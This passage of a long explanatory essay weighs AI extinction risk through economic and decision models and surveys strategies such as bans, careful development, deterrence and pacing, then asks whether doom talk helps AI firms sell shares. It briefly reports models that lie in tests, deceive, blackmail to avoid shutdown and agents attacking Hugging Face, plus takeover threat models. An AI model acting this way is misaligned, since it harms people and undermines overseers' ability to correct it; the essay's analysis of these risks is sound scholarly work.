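They don't claim to know these probabilities. They calculate the highest immediate risk of extinction a planner would accept for growth rates of 5% to 40% a year with AI, against 1.75% without it. They also vary the discount rate from 0.2% to 5% and the curvature of the utility function from 0.7 to 2. In their preferred case, AI raises growth to 30%, the discount rate is 3% and the curvature is 1.5, which gives a limit of 0.28%. The limit is 45% with logarithmic utility (a curvature of 1) and about 0.001% with a curvature of 2.

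This planner worries much less about a distant catastrophe. In the preferred case, the planner would accept AI that was certain to kill everyone, as long as it did so at least 196 years after taking over. At a discount rate of 3%, everything after that date carries only 0.28% of the total weight. That discount rate is wrong if the lives of people born in 200 years matter as much as our own. In the same case, the planner would never build the AI if the danger kept rising with the logarithm of consumption.

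The limit of 0.28% is much lower than any in Jones's table, even though the curvature is lower than 2 and growth is three times as fast. The difference comes from the starting point. Growiec and Prettner give zero utility to consumption at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. Today's utility is therefore already 99.5% of the maximum, so even infinite wealth could add only half a percent. This also implies that a year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption, or $17 million for an average American, whereas Jones's evidence suggests $250,000. Adjusting only the starting point to match Jones's figure raises the limit to about 16%.

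Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to make AI safe if nobody could stop its development. Even with logarithmic utility, which makes the planner more tolerant of risk, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But the planner's world grows by 30% a year, so people could lose seven-eighths of their income and be back where they started in seven years. People today have no such growth to look forward to, so the result doesn't show that they should give up 87.5% of their consumption. The conclusion that the world spends too little is better supported than the figure, since Jones reaches it with much more modest assumptions.

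### If only people now alive count

In Bostrom's earlier estimates, people who don't yet exist accounted for almost all of the stakes. In his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he leaves those people out and asks what would be best for everyone alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and he observes that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

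Bostrom supposes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing and kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Building it at once, with a probability *x* that it kills everyone, raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below 97%.

This result depends heavily on treating every extra year as equally valuable, even one a thousand years away. As Bostrom says himself, few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. If we discount future years at 3%, a rate he uses elsewhere in the paper, the limit falls from 97% to 44%. The result also depends on how much medicine would extend people's lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit without discounting would be 33%.

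Developers could also delay superintelligence instead of launching it now or never. Suppose safety research cuts the remaining risk of extinction by a tenth each year. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting a year lowers it by 5 percentage points, while about 2.5% of people die in the meantime. Waiting is worth it at first, but the benefit shrinks as the risk falls. Bostrom's formula, which leaves out discounting, gives a best delay of about nine years, by which time the risk is 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is eight months, and if it starts at 5%, there should be no delay. In more detailed versions, where safety research speeds up once the finished system is available to study, he often finds that developers should pause for months or a few years before releasing it.

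People of different ages should want superintelligence launched at different times. At the same rate of safety progress, someone who expects to live ten more years does best if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to 48%, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait until it is 13%. Whoever launches a superintelligence also decides for everyone, including people who would refuse, whereas a heart patient can decide about surgery for himself. Even if a launch would raise average life expectancy, that doesn't settle whether anyone may impose the risk on people who would refuse it.

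In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström treats Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. At 58, Häggström worries that AI may kill him before he is 65. In a note at the top of the paper's forum version, Bostrom warns that a full judgement would have to include important factors he left out. One of these is future generations, and counting them as he did in 2013 would make long delays worthwhile for even small reductions in risk.

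### The Kelly rule

Some people draw a simpler lesson about extreme stakes from gambling, which is that one should never bet everything, even when the odds are good. In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out what share of her money a gambler should stake if she can bet repeatedly and wants her money to grow as fast as possible in the long run.

Suppose she has a 60% chance of winning each bet at even odds, so that she either doubles her stake or loses it. If she stakes a share *f* of her money every time, a win multiplies what she has by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Over many bets, her money grows at an average logarithmic rate of

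0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*)

per bet. This is highest when *f* is 0.2, so she should stake 20%. Her money then grows by about 2% per bet.

In the next table, she starts with $100 and makes 100 bets. The middle column shows what she has if she wins exactly 60 of them, and the last column shows the expected value over all possible results.

| Share staked each time | After 60 wins and 40 losses | Expected value |
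|---|---|---|
| 10% | $450 | $724 |
| 20% | $749 | $5,050 |
| 40% | $78 | $220,000 |
| 100% | $0 | $8.3 billion |

Staking everything has by far the highest expected value, but a single loss leaves the bettor with nothing to bet. Her chance of winning ten times in a row is 0.6%, and of winning a hundred times in a row less than one in 10²². The entire expected value of $8.3 billion comes from winning all hundred bets. Staking 40% is also too much, because she ends up poorer even though she wins more often than she loses.

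Accepting every gamble with a positive expected value can make disaster almost certain if the gambles keep coming and any one of them could be fatal. If each new generation of AI carried a 1% risk of extinction, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred generations.

But Kelly's remedy is to bet less, and humanity can't risk a fifth of itself and keep the rest safe. Developers can release a system to a few users first, which limits ordinary accidents, but a superintelligence able to kill everyone might not stay confined to those users. They can also make the catastrophe less likely through testing and research, but a 1% chance of losing everything is not the same as a certain loss of 1%, which a gambler can recover from.

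Kelly's argument also relies on a long series of bets. If people build superintelligence only once, and it either kills them or ends the danger, there is no long run in which growth rates could determine the outcome. A gambler can also keep her money by not betting, whereas people who refuse to build superintelligence still grow old and face pandemics and war.

Kelly's gambler and Jones's planner also differ in how they treat total loss. The gambler acts as if her utility were the logarithm of her wealth, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so she will never risk losing everything. The planner also has logarithmic utility but accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction, because Jones scores death at zero, only six points below life today. If he scored it at minus infinity, the planner would refuse any AI that added a risk of extinction to a world without one. But every real policy,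 including a permanent ban on AI, leaves some chance of extinction. Every policy would therefore have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the planner couldn't rank them, as in the earlier problem of infinite losses.

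## How the same stakes lead to opposite safety strategies

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives could be lost by delaying a future that might hold astronomical numbers of people. It still argues that the size of that future is a reason for caution rather than speed. Many people who want to put AI safety first rely on this argument, but they disagree about whether safety means banning superintelligence, building it carefully, or threatening anyone who gets close to building it.

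### What a delay costs

Bostrom supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people, for a total of 10²³ people at a time. If each person lives for a hundred years, every second of delay in settling the supercluster means more than 10¹³ fewer lives. If the people are simulations running on computers powered by the stars, he estimated that each second of delay means about 10²⁹ fewer lives.

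On these figures, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. But extinction would lose the whole future, not one second of it. Call the value of each year of that future *V* and its length in years *T*. A delay of *D* years loses *V* × *D*. Lowering the risk of extinction by *Δ* gains *Δ* × *V* × *T*. The two are equal when

*D* = *Δ* × *T*.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If *T* is only one billion, one percentage point less risk is worth a delay of

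0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years.

Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of "over 10 million years". The value of each year cancels out, so the result is the same whether a second is worth 10¹³ lives or 10²⁹. By the same calculation, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about one in a hundred million.

How much delay is worth accepting for safety depends on how long we expect the future to last. In Thorstad's simplest model, with a 20% risk of extinction in every century, surviving this century is worth only five centuries of value, so reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about five years of delay. Ranking safety as far above speed as Bostrom did requires believing that the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there.

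Under the same formula, a ten-year delay does more harm than good if it raises the risk by more than one in a hundred million, perhaps because a more reckless developer builds superintelligence first. Bostrom concluded that people who want as many happy lives as possible should above all minimise existential risk, but his argument doesn't establish whether building superintelligence would raise or lower that risk. They need further premises to decide that, and people who agree about the stakes have chosen very different ones.

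### Do not build it

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, add the premises that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and that governments could enforce a ban on building one. They defend the first premise in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by comparing AI with spaceflight. When fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal in 1967, NASA's engineers knew the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded.

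AI developers can't investigate failures in this way, because they train their models rather than design the parts. When a model misbehaves, they retrain it until it does so less often, without finding out what went wrong. That may be good enough for a chatbot. But Yudkowsky and Soares think a hostile superintelligence wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so nobody would get to learn from the first failure. If they are right, being careful would make a developer only slightly safer.

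As for the second premise, Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposed in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that governments cap the computing power used to train and run AI. He would still allow powerful AI tools, but not machines that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill along these lines on 23 September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes banning superintelligence outright and pausing all advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, and offending companies a "corporate death penalty". The bill's definition of superintelligence covers any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That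 is a much lower threshold than far exceeding the best humans. The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). OpenAI models have already lied in tests, so a strict reading might cover systems that people use today.

The main objection to a mandatory American pause is that if other countries, such as China, carried on, it might change only who built superintelligence first. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose such a pause without an international agreement. Sanders and Casar would have the government seek a worldwide ban and use export controls in the meantime, but US law can't compel China to agree to a ban.

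In *Automation and Its Discontents*, the philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred call for a long-lasting ban on frontier research, but they warn against banning only the use of AI. Under a use-only ban, investors could keep funding more capable systems while they waited for the ban to lapse. Developers would then release those systems suddenly, without the gradual testing that happens when they put each new model into use.

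### Build it first, and carefully

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic started from the opposite premise, that someone will build superintelligence whatever they do. In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The two co-founded OpenAI that December, and the email came out in Musk's later lawsuit against the company.

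Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to show that a careful company can also succeed commercially, so that others copy it, a strategy he calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, describes one way this works. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

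This is the best argument for the strategy, because the company's influence doesn't depend on winning. A firm outside the industry could not compete for recruits or study advanced models. Amodei also rejects comparing AI development to a dice roll with fixed odds, since the odds depend on how people build the technology.

The objection is that every developer can reason the same way, and each one that does makes the premise truer for the rest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thinks Amodei in effect committed Anthropic to racing when he said others would go ahead regardless.

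Invented figures can show how much depends on the premise. Suppose a careless developer's superintelligence would have a 20% chance of killing everyone and a careful developer's 10%. If the careless developer is certain to build, a careful rival with an even chance of finishing first lowers the risk from 20% to 15%. But if competition makes both hurry and increases each one's risk by a third, the overall risk returns to 20%. And if there was a 30% chance that the careless developer would have given up without a rival, the risk was only 14% before the careful developer joined, so joining raises it to 15% even if nobody hurries.

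Amodei grants part of this, writing that a company in the lead has the most influence over its rivals' behaviour, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. Outsiders can't easily check that, because nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic.

### Deter rival states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, relies on governments' fear of one another. It also assumes that states can see a rival approaching superintelligence and can stop it. A state might begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks against a training project, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. If every great power expects this response, none has much reason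 to rush for dominance. The paper calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Deterrence has an advantage over a treaty because it doesn't require trust. A rival's superintelligence threatens a state whether the rival controls it or loses control of it, so the state has a selfish reason to intervene.

But progress towards superintelligence is harder to recognise than a nuclear attack, because it happens inside computers and may look like ordinary business. A state has reason to strike if the probability that its rival is about to succeed, multiplied by the harm it expects from that success, exceeds the harm from the war it might start. If it thinks the rival's success would be a thousand times worse than the war, any probability above one in a thousand is enough. If it thinks the loss would have no limit, any suspicion would justify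 an attack. The higher a government believes the stakes are, the more credible its threat becomes, but the more likely it also is to attack because of a false alarm.

### Build it faster

People who want to go faster add the premise that delay would cause more deaths than it prevents. Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that this could be right if only people now alive count, because those who die before a cure for ageing arrives gain nothing from it. Amodei also feels this urgency, although he wants to slow down. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

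About 62 million people die every year, roughly 0.8% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay loses as many lives, in expectation, as 0.8 percentage points of extinction risk. In Bostrom's other calculation, which counts future people, a year's delay is equivalent to one ten-millionth of a percentage point of extinction risk, which is about eight million times smaller.

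If a year's delay would lower the risk by more than 0.8 percentage points, the argument doesn't support going as fast as possible, even if only living people count. People who think the danger is around 10% may well expect a year of good safety research to do that. The 0.8 figure assumes that superintelligence would end death at once. If it saved only a tenth of the people who now die each year, the threshold would drop to 0.08 points. Someone who favours speed has to believe that the danger is already small or that extra time would hardly reduce it.

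### Amodei's call for slower progress

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei shifted from building first towards restraint. In January he had mainly asked for transparency laws and limits on chip exports, but now he wanted AI companies to improve their models more slowly.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he feared that within six to twelve months a similar, more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

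He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law might forbid such a deal.
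3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack, so researchers can learn from them how such behaviour arises. He believes slowing down could greatly reduce the risk of a serious disaster if it delayed critical AI abilities by a year or two.

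*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) contains a mathematical model of what the extra time could buy. In the model, researchers accumulate safety knowledge month by month. Half of their usual progress needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing devoted to safety. If developers multiply that share by *k*, safety research runs at

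1/2 + 1/2 × √*k*

times its usual speed. Quadrupling the share makes research one and a half times as fast, and doubling the speed takes nine times the share. Halving the pace of AI progress also gives researchers twice as long before models reach any given level. So in this model time is hard to replace with money. The model also lets the productivity of safety research depend on how capable the AI is, which fits Amodei's point about 2023.

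However, the square root and the even split are assumptions. The model also counts the danger only until AI outperforms the top experts, on the assumption that an AI still under control at that point could help align its successors. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject that assumption, since they expect the worst danger from systems far beyond human ability.

Amodei has not joined them. In the November essay he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He still assumes that others will build superintelligence, but no longer believes that a careful company can make the race safe mostly by example. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also wants to keep advanced chips from China and protect American models from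 theft and copying, so that Beijing can't use a slowdown to get ahead.

That condition makes the third step harder. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto Romero quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times calling the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. President Trump also rejected the slowdown. Washington and Beijing agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but sharing incident reports is much easier than agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

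### Maxipok and the futures in between

People who accept Bostrom's argument also use the stakes to decide which problems deserve attention. His rule of thumb, maxipok, is short for "maximise the probability of an OK outcome", where an OK outcome is any that avoids existential catastrophe. Someone who follows it would judge each of these strategies only by its effect on the probability of such a catastrophe.

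*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, uses an example to show how the Maxipok rule can go wrong. In its example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of wiping out humanity this century. A strong world government would reduce that chance to zero but impose lasting authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable. If a free future is worth 100, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without the world government and 95 with it, yet Maxipok still recommends the world government.

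The Forethought researchers split the effect of any action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the value of the future if humanity does avoid it. An action that changes *P* to *P*′ and *K* to *K*′ then changes the expected value by

(*P*′ − *P*) × *K* + *P*′ × (*K*′ − *K*).

For the world government, the first part is 0.01 × 100 = +1 and the second is 1 × (−5) = −5, so the total is −4. Maxipok is reliable only if the second part is always small. That would be true if nearly every possible future were either close to the best or close to worthless. The researchers call this premise Dichotomy and argue against it.

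Bostrom accepted something like it because he thought many reasonably good civilisations might improve over time until they were close to the best. The Forethought researchers reply by imagining a dictator who never dies and never loses power. He might discover what is morally good and not care, or he might avoid finding out in case it changed his mind. Such a future could be anything from wonderful to terrible, depending on what he wanted.

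A more sophisticated defence is that, because people soon have enough luxuries for themselves, an extremely rich civilisation might spend most of its resources on doing good, even if its members cared about that only slightly. But people can have unlimited selfish desires, such as wanting to be richer than everyone else. They can also be wrong about what is good, and might, for example, cover the galaxy with temples to a god who doesn't exist.

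A ceiling on value would support Dichotomy better. If a hundred billion people were living in peace and freedom, all wonderfully happy, few of us would accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a 0.1% chance of something even better. This suggests that such a future is already near the top. On the bounded scale from earlier, *n* / (*n* + 10 billion), it scores 0.91 out of 1. But a ceiling this low also removes the astronomical stakes. Today's eight billion people, if they were all happy, would score 0.44, so even a future that filled the universe would be only a little over twice as good. Someone who defends maxipok this way can't also claim that the future is worth 10³⁰ times as much as the present.

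The researchers add that several groups may divide the future's resources and use them in different ways, which would give the future an intermediate value overall. They still consider existential risk important. But if superintelligence makes some arrangement of power permanent, who holds power could matter as much as whether humanity survives.

Each strategy discussed here carries a serious risk of oppression. Governments would need strong surveillance powers to enforce a worldwide ban, a careful company that built superintelligence first might end up ruling everyone, and a standoff between great powers could leave each of them free to oppress its own people. Comparing the strategies only by their probability of extinction leaves out this risk.

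### Whether safety work makes the eventual failure worse

Even someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe might have reason to avoid some safety work. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she will die instead of breaking an ankle.

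The three philosophers argue that AI safety may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises: AI will certainly fail at some point, a more powerful AI will probably do more harm when it fails, safety measures allow AI to become more powerful before its first failure, and people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. They define a failure as an event that kills at least 10,000 people.

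Suppose the first failure would kill 10,000 people if it came soon, but a million if safety work postponed it. The safety work saves lives only if it brings the chance of the later failure below 1%. If the later failure would kill all eight billion people, the chance has to fall below about one in 800,000. The philosophers doubt that anyone can make AI that reliable. Safety depends on people and institutions that make mistakes, and it requires precision, which random destruction does not.

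There is some evidence for the third premise. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that training chatbots on human feedback, a method for aligning them with what people want, was arguably crucial to making them useful and therefore profitable. Those profits help pay for more powerful models.

A reader in a LessWrong discussion of the paper replied that the story doesn't fit the main safety measure Yudkowsky wants, which is a halt. Unlike chalk, a halt keeps the climber from going any higher. This is a good objection to the claim that safety measures in general are harmful, but the argument still applies to developers who make AI safer in order to release it and build the next model.

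Another weakness of the argument is that an early fall helps only if it ends the climb or teaches the climber something. If she climbs again as soon as her ankle heals, she suffers both the small fall and the fatal one. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would learn the right lesson from a small AI disaster. After a terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus, for example, developers might say the world urgently needs better AI for defense. Covid-19 gave governments strong reason to restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous, yet such research continued largely unhindered.

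Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, go further and suggest that people who want a ban might do better to let accidents happen and use them as warnings. Sterri and Skjelbred object that it is probably wrong to let people be seriously harmed for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. The accident would also have to be bad enough to alarm the public but not so bad that nobody could recover, and such an accident may never happen.

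They propose using anger over lost jobs instead. Because a slow loss of jobs might not provoke enough anger, they say this could mean supporting faster automation for now. The danger of extinction thus becomes their reason to speed up the spread of AI in order to stop it. They admit that the plan is ethically dubious, and that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power or make terrorism more likely.

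### Whether the warnings speed up the race

Talk of enormous stakes could speed up AI development by making the prize look bigger, or slow it down by making the danger look worse. Suppose a developer can hurry, which adds 10 percentage points to its chance of winning a prize worth *P* and 2 points to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost it *L*. It gains by hurrying if

0.10 × *P* > 0.02 × *L*,

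that is, if the catastrophe is less than five times as bad as the prize is good. Multiplying both by a thousand changes nothing, as before, so a speech about the stakes speeds up the race only if the developer believes more of what it hears about the prize than about the danger. If its rival hurries too, neither gains an advantage and the risk of catastrophe goes up by 4 points.

Trump seems to have believed mainly in the rewards of building superintelligence first. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", he said in September 2026, according to Roll Call, and he promised to keep the United States ahead of China. Sanders used the word "superintelligence" that same week to argue for a ban. Claims that the first to build superintelligence will control the future are especially likely to encourage racing, because they make each side fear losing as well as want to win.

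The founding of OpenAI is the clearest evidence that warnings have sped up the race. Musk and Altman had both publicly called AI a threat to humanity's existence, and Altman's email shows that he wanted to start a new laboratory partly because he thought nobody could stop the technology. Former OpenAI employees who worried about safety later founded Anthropic. Fear of superintelligence helped create two of the companies now leading its development. Other companies might have taken their place, but probably not in exactly the same way or at the same time.

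It is harder to show that the warnings keep the race going now. Amodei blames commercial incentives for pushing developers to cut corners, and those would remain if everyone stopped talking about extinction. Warnings have also produced some restraint. After Amodei's September essay, Altman agreed to let outside evaluators into OpenAI, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and that major AI companies were still investing heavily in more capable systems. Admitting evaluators does little to reduce a developer's lead. By November Amodei was asking for a legal speed limit, which would reduce it much more.

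## Whether talk of danger helps AI companies sell shares and products

People who think AI companies profit from talk of danger usually argue that when a company warns its technology could end civilisation, it implies that the technology is extraordinarily powerful, and so must be worth a lot of money. They think this leads investors to pay more for the company's shares and customers to buy more of its products.

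### From criti-hype to doom trolling

The charge began as a complaint about companies' critics. Doug Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, credits the term to Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, and came across it in a 2021 post by the writer Cory Doctorow. Criti-hype is criticism that takes a company's boasts about its technology as true but presents them as bad news. Doctorow thinks, for example, that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling investors a "mind-control ray", meaning that he exaggerates how well Meta's technology gets people to buy things. A critic who warns that Meta can control minds repeats that exaggeration to investors.

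By 2026 the usual complaint was that AI companies spread the alarm themselves. In April the columnist Parmy Olson called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. She recalled that OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 because it was supposedly too dangerous, then released it anyway, which mainly made people more curious about OpenAI. Anthropic had just made a similar announcement about Mythos, a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software, and had let only a few companies, such as Apple and Amazon, use it. Olson granted that outsiders couldn't tell how far Anthropic was exaggerating. The agents that attacked Hugging Face that July exploited such flaws, so this kind of danger, at least, was real.

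In June the computer scientist Cal Newport named the practice "doom trolling" in *Dear AI Companies*. He imagines Ford publishing a glossy report warning that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames and that Ford can do nothing about it while less careful carmakers exist. Newport argues that AI companies that believe their warnings should stop work at once and try to stop everyone else, and that those that don't are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

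This leaves out a developer who believes the warnings but also believes that someone worse will build the technology anyway. That may be a bad reason to carry on, but it isn't a marketing trick. In a later post, Newport himself makes a very different accusation, guessing that the companies' leaders are driven by something like a religious faith that superintelligence will heal or destroy the world.

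In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He insisted that this was not a marketing stunt. The next month Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, replied in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be both true and good advertising. His version of the argument therefore doesn't depend on motives. He jokes that AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. He also thinks companies with such enormous valuations need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing makes a technology sound more powerful than the possibility that it could cause extinction.

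### Where the reasoning is weak

Newport's truck example shows a problem with the first step, since nobody would conclude from Ford's report that the truck was unusually fast. A danger suggests power only when it comes from what the product does well. Mythos is an example, because finding software flaws helps defenders for the same reason it helps attackers. But a model that blackmails people to avoid being shut down is a worse product for most buyers, even if only a clever model could do it.

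Serazio's joke also skips a step, because the power to destroy a city doesn't make a technology, such as the hydrogen bomb, useful for everyday work. Even if AI turns out to be worth trillions of dollars, competitors might force prices down or governments might take the profits, leaving little for any one company's shareholders.

Warnings might also help a company without making its technology look powerful. Olson cites research going back to the 1940s which found that admitting an argument's weaknesses often makes it more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical listeners. A drug company that is frank about side effects could benefit in the same way. So if buyers did respond well to a warning, they might be rewarding candour rather than falling for criti-hype.

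### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 is the best available test, because the company had to describe both the danger and the opportunity to potential investors. Reporters first saw a confidential draft of the prospectus in September. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that about 80 of the draft's 261 main pages covered risks and 48 described the business.

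The public version followed on 26 October. An Associated Press story, Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. Risk factors are statements, required by securities law, of what could harm the company or its investors. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and sold shares to the public in June, had 38 pages of them. In the section on misuse, Anthropic warns that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It says elsewhere that models might resist shutdown or try to blackmail people, and that new models might arrive too fast for anyone to make them safe.

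The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing is a poor measure of how much the company talks about extinction, because dozens of the pages cover other risks. Jay Ritter of the University of Florida points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that most companies that sell shares list many risks. Anthropic's list includes losing key staff, local opposition to data centres, spies who apply for jobs under false names, and a shortage of computing power. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* adds the concentration of advanced chip factories in Taiwan.

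Zvi Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's prospectus closely, thinks the company plays down the danger "quite a lot" in it. He found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, and in the passive voice, and treats the problem of controlling AI mostly as a routine one. He thinks the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. This counts against the view that talk of extinction is a sales pitch, since the prospectus was written for potential investors. It doesn't refute that view, because lawyers write prospectuses cautiously and investors had already seen more dramatic warnings in Amodei's essays and the news.

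Anthropic was less restrained about the benefits. It told investors that AI could cure cancer, Alzheimer's disease and heart disease, according to Stephen Turner's *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the company also cited an estimate that AI would add $22.5 trillion to the world economy by 2031, and suggested that the figure was probably too low. World output was $118 trillion in 2025. In the video for investors, Amodei promised "an age of miracles" if people do this right, though he also spoke of managing the risks, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

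Anthropic's founders do connect danger with power in their letter to shareholders, writing that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". But they present danger as a consequence of power, while Serazio imagines a buyer who takes danger as evidence of power. Investors had already been offered the prospect of cures and trillions of dollars, so they hardly needed talk of extinction to think that the technology might be powerful.

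Talk of danger may have helped Anthropic's founders keep control of the company. A single special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so ordinary shareholders can't outvote them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's unusual structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. But founders can keep control without warning of extinction, as Mark Zuckerberg did when Facebook sold shares in 2012.

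### What the analysts said

Two months before the sale, Emily Peck (2026) asked analysts and investors whether such warnings worried them. Her Axios article, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, reported that the warnings mostly didn't. Naveen Sarma of the rating agency S&P said that whether a company might end civilisation didn't usually come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said investors were looking at revenue. He also thought the attention was welcome, since a company about to sell shares wants people to talk about it.

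Peck describes another reason why danger might be good for business. If AI is a serious threat, companies and governments have to buy AI to defend themselves. This is plausible for hacking, since a bank that expects AI to find the holes in its software may need AI to find them first. But no bank can buy a product that would protect it from a hostile superintelligence, so the argument applies much better to warnings about hacking than to warnings about extinction.

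Others saw risks for shareholders. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that some of his peers feared the talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in the company, which would shrink their own. Mark Malek of the brokerage Siebert worried more about an ordinary failure, such as the faulty software update that cost the security company CrowdStrike a good part of its market value.

An investor might care about a disaster like CrowdStrike's but ignore the possibility of extinction, because all investments become worthless if everyone dies, so that possibility gives her no reason to prefer one to another. Mowshowitz makes this point about Anthropic's bonds and shares.

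In an invented example, an ordinary share and an AI company's share cost the same. If humanity survives, the ordinary share will be worth $105, and the AI company's share has an even chance of being worth $150 or $70, which averages $110. The table shows each share's expected value under different dangers.

| Danger | AI share | Ordinary share |
|---|---|---|
| None | $110 | $105 |
| 10% chance of extinction, whether or not the AI company succeeds | $99 | $94.50 |
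| 20% chance of extinction, but only if the AI company succeeds | $95 | $94.50 |
| 10% chance that the government takes half the AI company without paying | $104.50 | $105 |

A 10% chance of extinction reduces the value of both investments by a tenth, so the AI share is still the better buy. A 10% chance that the government takes half the company makes the AI share the worse buy. If only a successful AI company could kill everyone, and the total risk is still 10%, the AI share loses almost all of its advantage, because the investor is less likely to be alive when it pays $150.

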